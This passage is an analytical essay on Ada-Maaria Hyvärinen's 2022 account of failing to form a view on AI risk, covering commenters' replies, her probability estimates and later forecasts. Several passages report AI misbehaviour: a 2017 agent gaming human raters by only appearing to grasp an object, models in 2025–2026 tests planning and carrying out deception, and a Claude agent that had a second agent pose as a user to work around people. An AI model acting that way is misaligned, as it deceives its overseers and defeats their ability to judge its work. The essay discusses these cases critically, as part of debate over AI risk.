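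Some of the assumptions she was looking for may never have been written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, notes that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices. In Finland, Hyvärinen had no access to these conversations.

One commenter under her post restated the argument without the jargon, describing training as a search through possible programs for one whose outputs pass a test. The test is easy to write if the program labels pictures of animals. It is harder if the program designs drugs, and harder still if it has to cut carbon emissions without doing anything people find morally wrong. Developers can also check only some of the possible inputs, and the more powerful the program, the more damage one bad output can do. The commenter put the risk of an AI existential catastrophe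 in the next century at around 10%. This version still depends on powerful systems, so it doesn't answer her questions about data, but it shows that the argument can be made without saying what an AI "wants".

### Deception or bad labels

Her best example of misleading language came from the course. In the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which an agent was doing better. A second model learned a reward from those choices, and the agent trained on that reward. A simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Ngo's curriculum called this an agent learning to "deceive the human evaluator". Hyvärinen described it instead as "human evaluators being bad at labeling images".

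She was right about the agent, which needed no idea that a person was watching or what that person believed. Training made movements more frequent when they got good ratings. She also had a practical reason for caring about the word, because the field has a separate concept of *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a different goal. Readers who meet both uses may think that researchers had already observed deceptive alignment in 2017.

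Her description of the problem as bad labelling, however, leaves out that training rewarded the agent for finding the angle from which people judged wrongly. A developer could fix random mistakes by hiring more careful people, but these mistakes were not random, and a more capable agent could find errors that careful people also miss.

Ngo accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage. He now writes that deliberate deception is "likely beyond the capabilities of current agents" but that simpler behaviours can have a similar effect. He now says that the 2017 agent "misled" its evaluator and that the 2020 reward model, which he had previously described as deceived, "misclassified" what its agent did. He kept the warning that training can reward manipulative actions.

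Ngo's remark about current agents was reasonable in 2022 but is now out of date. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in tests during 2025 and 2026 researchers have read models planning to give someone a false impression and then watched them do it. The Claude agent that Christiano described in Toronto had a second agent pose as a user. Bad labelling does not explain that, because a fake user only helps if somebody believes it is real. Hyvärinen wrote in 2022 that GPT-3 could not purposefully lie to her because it did not know what was true, but this argument no longer applies to the leading models.

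Many of these tests were designed to elicit deception, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Their written reasoning may not show everything that led to an action. The evidence therefore supports the claim that models can deceive as a means to an end, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use, or of whether any of them has a lasting hidden goal.

### Performed and real scepticism

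At first Hyvärinen sorted the course readings into "trivially true" and "irrelevant, not how anything works". She became more talkative over the weeks, and her friends in Finland began asking her to write her thoughts down instead of telling her to read more. After the meetings, though, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She realized she had been taking part in a "me but AI safety compatible" mode, in which she accepted loose assumptions about future systems, compared machine learning with animal learning without hesitation, used the right slang and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on.

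When she met a good argument in this mode, she revised the opinions she was performing but not her own intuitions. She jokingly compared this to inner misalignment, in which a system looks right in training but its real goal is something else. This helps explain why months of discussion changed her doubts about AI risk so little, though not why she had them in the first place, since they were older than the mode. She did not want to drop the mode altogether, because it let her talk to and learn from people who might not have had the patience for her uncertainty.

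Oliver Sourbut, who had led a group on the course, commented that he deliberately encouraged scepticism about all the material, since many of the arguments use ill-defined terms or are speculative. Hyvärinen answered that everyone she had met in AI safety would agree with that. She added that with five people discussing five texts in an hour and a half, each person had only three or four minutes per text. More importantly, she said, a facilitator who doesn't know a participant cannot tell real doubts from those raised because participants are expected to think critically and then reach roughly the field's conclusions. Sourbut called that a "terrible terrible failure mode".

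She suggested a remedy from her first year of mathematics, when a professor told students that "I did not understand anything" was a valid question. Sourbut thought mathematics was different, because a student who disagrees with the professor is almost always wrong, whereas AI safety has not yet earned that trust. Hyvärinen replied that her lecturers had tried to make students forget they were probably wrong, so that they would speak up anyway. I think her remedy suits AI safety better than mathematics, for the reason Sourbut gives. A confused beginner in a young field may have found a real gap, and others won't hear about it if only people with polished objections speak.

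### Explanations she rejected

Hyvärinen lists several explanations for her doubt that she thinks are false, including that she is bad at mathematics. She can name 15 people who are certainly better at it than she is, and only one of them is interested in AI safety. She also suspects she has more mathematical endurance than some of the enthusiasts. So in her circle, mathematical talent does not determine who is interested in AI safety. Her sample is small, but the explanation is poor anyway because the standard argument for AI risk uses hardly any mathematics.

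Another explanation for her doubt is that she can't get emotional about abstract risks. She replies that saving the world sounds highly motivating, and that when she donates to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, she doesn't picture the children her money helps. She may instead think that the number has a nice colour. She also knows people who are convinced without going about their day feeling that humanity might die this century. Her answer seems right to me, and in any case a person can believe in a danger without feeling much about it.

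Her answer to the charge that she is fixated on present-day ML is weaker. She argues that if ML produces AGI, ML's basic constraints must still hold, and that much AI safety work assumes ML will produce it. This is sound for constraints that really are basic, but a practitioner can easily mistake a limit of today's tools for a basic constraint. Hyvärinen told Caleb that her job included judging whether current technology could solve a client's problem, where it is better to err on the side of caution. The same caution biases a forecast of what other people will build over decades. She said she tried to correct for this, and conceded that she might be thinking "too much inside the box" of her daily work.

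Ngo guessed that she was unconvinced largely because she applied an unusually high level of rigour. Another commenter thought she was uncomfortable with uncertainty and preferred well-defined problems, and she agreed about the discomfort. Either trait could explain why she held back from a view, but not why her intuition leaned towards AI being less of a big deal. Caleb, whose intuition leaned the other way, could not fully explain his own either. He suspected that much of the intuition on both sides came from differing prior beliefs. If so, he warned, EA would attract people who already share its intuitions, while others would find it hard to defend theirs.

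Hyvärinen thought that motivated reasoning, letting a preferred outcome steer one's judgement, was an issue for her, though "not necessarily in the direction you think". Being convinced of AI risk would have given her a hugely important and neglected problem to work on, with funding, people she admired and a use for her five years of experience. It would also have meant deciding that her teachers and almost everyone she worked with were wrong. She thought she might have been better off emotionally if she could have pressed a button to become convinced on a deep rational level.

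The opposite conclusion frightened her more. If EA was wrong about one of its main priorities, she reasoned, something was wrong with how it made decisions, and she might have to leave a movement she loved or keep quiet about what she thought. This inference is too strong, because a movement that bets on uncertain dangers will sometimes be badly wrong even if it reasons well. She would have to look at how it reached the mistake. But her fear explains her position rather well, since either answer would have been painful and she could put off the pain by not answering. When she asked her friends in EA, they said they would stay friends with her even if she defaulted to thinking AI safety was unimportant. She concluded that the demand for a coherent opinion came from herself.

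### Whether she needed a view

Geoffrey Irving, a senior AI safety researcher, told her she didn't need to have a view on AI risk. He wrote that it would be ideal if she worked on something other than AGI safety, and that plenty of other important work did not depend on whether the risk was real. As an organiser, she could say that she had thought about it a fair amount without reaching a satisfactory conclusion, and even that a senior person had given her permission not to have a view. One reader found this "cultish" and asked why anyone would need permission to think something. Irving explained that he had meant it as a joke, for use on people who asked why she wasn't deferring to others, and agreed that it read badly.

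Another commenter objected to the advice, arguing that few people with ML experience had examined the arguments as carefully as Hyvärinen had, and that if she continued, she might find assumptions the field had failed to state, or an actual flaw. Hyvärinen also wanted to continue, since AI was still the existential risk she was best placed to understand, and she needed to understand it to compare causes. Irving found this reasonable. He thought she would be more likely to reach the right view if she didn't feel bad about possibly never having one.

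Neel Nanda describes a similar experience of entering the field in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*. People told him to form an "inside view", a chain of reasoning from basic beliefs to a conclusion that does not rely on trusting others. He felt he had to settle whether AI safety mattered, and which research was best, before he graduated, and the pressure almost made him give up. Instead he did three internships, asked researchers how their work would reduce the risk, and repeated their answers in his own words until they stopped correcting him. His views formed gradually, and after more than a year of full-time research he was still "very confused".

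Nanda concludes that people can act without an inside view, and that community builders in particular don't need one on hard technical questions. This supports Irving, but Nanda already accepted the rough argument that something smarter than people is scary, so when he deferred to researchers he knew roughly what he would end up believing. The experts Hyvärinen trusted disagreed about whether there was a problem at all. Nanda advises asking how much feedback experts get from the world, but neither her professors nor the AI safety researchers had any feedback on human extinction. His habit of paraphrasing seems more useful to her, since she complained that she could not model what other people believed.

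rachelAF, a commenter with an academic background in ML, thought this was so hard because there was no definitive argument, "just a collection of fuzzy arguments and intuitions", and someone who did not share the intuitions would not be convinced by hearing about them. She encouraged Hyvärinen to write down concrete objections. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, interviewed 22 doubters within the movement that summer and also saw a demand for better communication of the arguments.

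In September 2022, a member of a local EA group who had worked on language models linked to Hyvärinen's post and criticized AI risk arguments more strongly than she had. They compared the claim that AI is an existential risk to a religious doctrine, because nobody can prove that a dangerous AI will never exist. They also complained about the lack of peer-reviewed research, which an AI safety researcher had excused partly by saying that other scientists would not understand the work. They asked why they should trust their friends in EA when the researchers they respected told them to stay away.

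The complaint about publication was fair, and AI safety researchers can't dismiss it if they want outsiders to trust them. The point about falsifiability holds for the broadest claim about AI risk, but it holds equally for the claim that AI will always be safe. Narrower claims can be tested. If models had become far more capable without ever deliberately misleading anyone, that would have been evidence against the prediction that they would deceive people.

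The founders of the AI company Mechanize have since made rachelAF's point as an accusation. They complain that there is no standard argument to answer, and suspect that people who reach the same conclusion for so many different reasons chose the conclusion first. Their business depends on AI progress, which is a reason to check the accusation but not to dismiss it. Most people who worry about AI risk would accept something like the six steps, so they do share an outline. But they disagree about how a system would come to have bad goals and whether today's methods would produce such a system, so an objection to one researcher's account may not apply to another's. Hyvärinen wanted to find the exact point where she disagreed, so she first had to know whose argument she was reading.

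## Her estimates of April 2022 and the evidence since

Hyvärinen accepted part of the argument for AI risk. Her reading had given her good replies to the usual reasons for thinking that AI safety will be easy. She did not believe that an intelligent system would learn human values "magically" while getting better at something else, which is why she objected to the paper-clip passage in her university's online course. In her experience, it was hard to get even a narrow model to do what she wanted. She would probably not board a spaceship steered by an ML system, because she had no idea how anyone could prove that the statistical model was working correctly. Steering a spaceship is much easier than carrying out "what humans want", which is fuzzy even to humans.

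She asked how anyone could believe safe AI was possible. She accepted that it is possible in theory as long as nobody has proved that the properties it needs contradict each other, but ML often falls short of the theoretical best in practice.

People don't demand proof of safety for most machines. If a spaceship makes 3,000 test flights without a crash, a statistician can be about 95% confident that it crashes less than once in a thousand flights, provided that later flights resemble the tests. A superintelligence may not meet that condition, because it may behave differently once it is strong. Her question is therefore a good one, but people can work on safety without being confident of success, as Christiano does.

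She also reasoned that safe AGI should be harder to build than AGI, because it is a special case. This is true, but the danger depends on how likely an AGI is to be safe once somebody has built one, and a special case can still be the usual one. Nearly all cars, for example, have working brakes.

She doubted that anyone would build AGI, but she could see how heavy reliance on strong, unsafe AI systems might be an existential risk, so AI governance made sense to her. When she raised her question at the local career club, a friend asked whether she thought AI would destroy humanity within a few decades and nobody could do anything about it. She did not think this at all. When a commenter under the post drew a similar conclusion, she replied that she considered safety hard rather than impossible, and that the consequences depended on how much power people gave to AI systems.

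### Three probabilities

Otto Barten, a commenter who was convinced of the danger and had just met her at an EA conference, suggested splitting the risk into three probabilities and multiplying them. Hyvärinen does not enjoy putting numbers on such things, but she agreed so that she could see later whether she had changed her mind, and by how much.

| | Hyvärinen | Barten |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 100 years | 1% | 50% |
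| Superintelligence, given AGI | 99% | 70% |
| Destruction of humanity, given superintelligence | 80% | 40% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14% |

Barten's total is almost 18 times hers because he put the chance of AGI at 50% and she put it at 1%. Their other figures narrow the gap. The total would be about 40% with his figure for AGI and her other figures, and about 0.3% with her figure for AGI and his other figures. She put the chance of destruction given AGI at 79%, far above the 28% given by Barten, who was already worried about AGI.

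The 40% assumes that "superintelligence" means the same thing in both rows, which may not be true. Her 99% was for the weaker kind that Russell describes, a team of AGIs that communicates better than a team of people. She gave Bostrom's kind a "much lower probability", without a number. Her 80% for destruction was a spontaneous guess, and she said it was hard to estimate without knowing the type of superintelligence. If she was picturing Bostrom's kind, the rows should not be multiplied. For example, if AGI led to his kind only a quarter of the time, and only his kind were dangerous, even Barten's 50% for AGI would give 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 10%.

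Her 0.8% estimate also excludes the risks from powerful systems without general intelligence, which she thought could be significant. Later in the exchange she called this a reason to take AI risk more seriously, since somebody is more likely to build either advanced narrow AI or AGI than to build AGI specifically. She gave no figure for the risk from AI as a whole.

Barten asked whether her 1% meant that AGI was nearly impossible or only far away. She did not think it was certainly impossible, and expected the odds to rise over a longer period, but she was "very pessimistic about anything like current ML methods leading to AGI". He replied that it was overconfident to be 99% sure that thousands of people would fail to find the right algorithms in a century. Spread evenly over the century, her figure comes to about one chance in 10,000 each year. That is a lot of confidence to place in a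 view she described to another commenter as a gut feeling, "but fairly sure". She knew that most AI researchers would have given a higher number.

A commenter named Colin argued that if intelligence is computation and computing power keeps growing, people could eventually reach AGI by simulating a whole brain, even if every other method failed. He gave no date, so his argument bears more on whether people will ever build AGI, which she also doubted, than on whether they will build it this century.

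### Where such numbers come from

Hyvärinen wanted to know how people estimate existential risks, and why AI should be a much likelier cause of catastrophe than biology. She had found it very hard to find any numbers. Joe Carlsmith had published a detailed answer a year earlier, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the risk up to 2070 into six claims, and the probability of each assumes that the ones before it are true:

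- People become able, at reasonable cost, to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at tasks that bring power (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems in use do seek power, and cause enormous damage (65%).
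- This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Without the 65% for feasibility, Carlsmith's original figures multiply to about 8%. The closest of Hyvärinen's estimates is her 79% for destruction given AGI. The two aren't exactly comparable, because Carlsmith's systems need not be fully general. But she was roughly ten times as pessimistic about this part of the argument as Carlsmith, a philosopher known for warning about AI risk.

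Carlsmith's method makes disagreements easy to find but much harder to settle. Someone who raised each of his figures except the last by 10 to 20 percentage points could reach 20% instead of 5%, and nobody has data that would rule this out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor press this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that induction fails here because there is no suitable class of past cases. Carlsmith's figures are subjective judgements, although he arranged them in a logical order.

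Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of such estimates in public policy. Hyvärinen wanted hers for comparing causes and noticing when her views changed, and a rough number is good enough for that. Barten could also see at once from her number which question to ask next. Another commenter advised her to consider the limits of each technology, specialists' views and any historical analogues, as well as likelihoods, when comparing AI with biology.

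Carlsmith later wrote an essay about a difficulty like hers, that even predictable progress may not feel real while advanced AI is still mostly abstract. He argues that people who expect future evidence to worry them more should be more worried already. Suppose someone gives AGI a 1% chance today but sees a one-in-four chance that new results will raise their estimate to 20% within five years. A quarter of 20% is 5%, so their 1% is already too low.

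### The argument from data

Hyvärinen's main argument for a low figure was that an ML model cannot learn patterns that its training data does not contain. Barten had mentioned algorithms and computing power, and she replied that as a data scientist she was "biased to think about available training data". She complained that enthusiasts sometimes confused her argument with the claim that a model can do nothing without a direct example of it. That claim is obviously false, since even narrow models regularly do things that their training data has no direct examples of.

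She applied the point to language models. Her gut feeling was that general intelligence could not come from a single source of data such as text, however much of it there was. She was happy about GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, because it showed that statistics can capture many properties of language. But she did not see it as a direct step towards an AI that automates science, because she doubted that the available data captured how to do science well.

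When Barten asked what data would be missing, Hyvärinen gave the example of an automatic doctor that examines and diagnoses patients. Patients can photograph themselves and take their own temperature, but they may not be able to tell whether a joint is moving normally. Doctors learn this with their hands, and nobody records it. To collect the data, doctors would have to wear gloves that track their hand positions during examinations, and someone would have to store the results with each doctor's interpretation. An online shop gathers data on purchases by selling things, but she saw no comparable process that would produce records of healthy joints. Much of the existing data is disorganised and hard to label afterwards.

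Barten answered that people do not learn medicine this way. They acquire general intelligence first, then learn particular skills from a few examples. He said a general AI could do the same, and could gather data by filming a moving joint, listening to it, or sending a robot to feel it. Hyvärinen agreed that a generally intelligent agent could plan how to gather the data it lacked. She added that self-driving cars already combined several kinds of data, and that a hundred years was a lot of time to collect more. She still felt that data was a limit, but said she would have to think about where that intuition came from.

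She perhaps conceded too much, because her objection was about how an AI would become general, and Barten's answer explains what it could do once it was. He accepted that becoming general was the hard part, for data as well as algorithms. He did not expect larger language models to be enough, but it bothered him that nobody could rule this out.

Elsewhere in the discussion, one commenter had asked her about combining deep learning with memory, automatically generated tasks and self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself. She replied by asking whether joining models together really made them better and more general, since her intuition, especially for language, was the opposite. But self-play bears directly on her argument, because the system produces its own training data and the rules of the game determine which moves worked. The system still cannot learn a pattern that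 is absent from its data, but that data can include patterns that no human ever recorded.

### How the argument from data has aged

Her view of GPT-3 has held up less well than her general point about data. Claude is a large language model like GPT-3, and the Claude agent that Christiano described in Toronto carried out a plan over several steps and worked around the people in its way. So the technology she saw as a showcase for statistics was a step towards systems that plan and act, though developers had to add a good deal to it.

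Her doubt about automating science is more convincing for some fields than for others. Missing data matters least in mathematics, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. A model can therefore practise on its own attempts and learn from arguments that nobody has written down. Most other research requires experiments, which are slower and more expensive, and a model cannot get their results just by writing more text.

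A useful diagnostic system may need less than her automatic doctor would. If a nurse or doctor can feel the joint and describe it in words, the system may not need records of hand movements. A person would still have to examine the patient, so her doubt about how a machine could obtain such findings by itself remains.

The leading models of 2026 provide only indirect evidence about her claim about text, because developers also train them on images and use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Text alone could be insufficient for general intelligence without preventing developers from building it. Hyvärinen moved towards this view in her last reply to Barten, where she wondered whether a model trained on text could learn to connect words to real objects by interacting with people, perhaps from only a few examples, though she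 worried that she was anthropomorphising.

### Forecasts, and what she has said since

In 2022, researchers' forecasts were already far from her 1%. Four months after the post, Grace (2022) reported a survey of ML researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction, but 48% gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero. An astronomer's answer of "0–10%", which had annoyed Hyvärinen when she was a student, describes this spread fairly well.

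In the larger survey of 2023, the corresponding date was earlier, at 2047. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel gave, on average, a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks.

That figure may not be a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel would choose that scenario if it happened and 15% would choose it if it did not. The panellist would then answer about 23%. Christiano's warning in November 2026 of a takeover within three years implies much faster progress than either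 survey of researchers suggests.

None of this gives a replacement for Hyvärinen's 1%, but we can calculate how much the evidence could change that estimate. Suppose the progress since 2022 is ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI this century as in one that doesn't. Then the 1% becomes about 9%, and with her other two figures the total risk rises from 0.8% to about 7%. The progress would have to be 99 times as likely to raise the 1% to Barten's 50% for AGI. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and someone who expects current methods to stall would choose a smaller one.

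Hyvärinen has not published new figures on the forum, and its collection *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies* contained no revision of her estimates as of February 2026. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, she wrote that she planned to spend a few hours finding out how people calculate the likelihood of existential risks. In a later comment in the collection, she writes that she has looked in various places and still has "no idea" what the best current AI forecasts or probability of doom would be.

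Her other posts up to May 2024 were about subjects such as local EA groups, Nordic culture and mental health advice, and none of their titles mentions AI risk. In March 2026 Hyvärinen still described herself in her forum profile as "confused about AI safety". People often forget to update their profiles, so this is weak evidence of what she thinks now.
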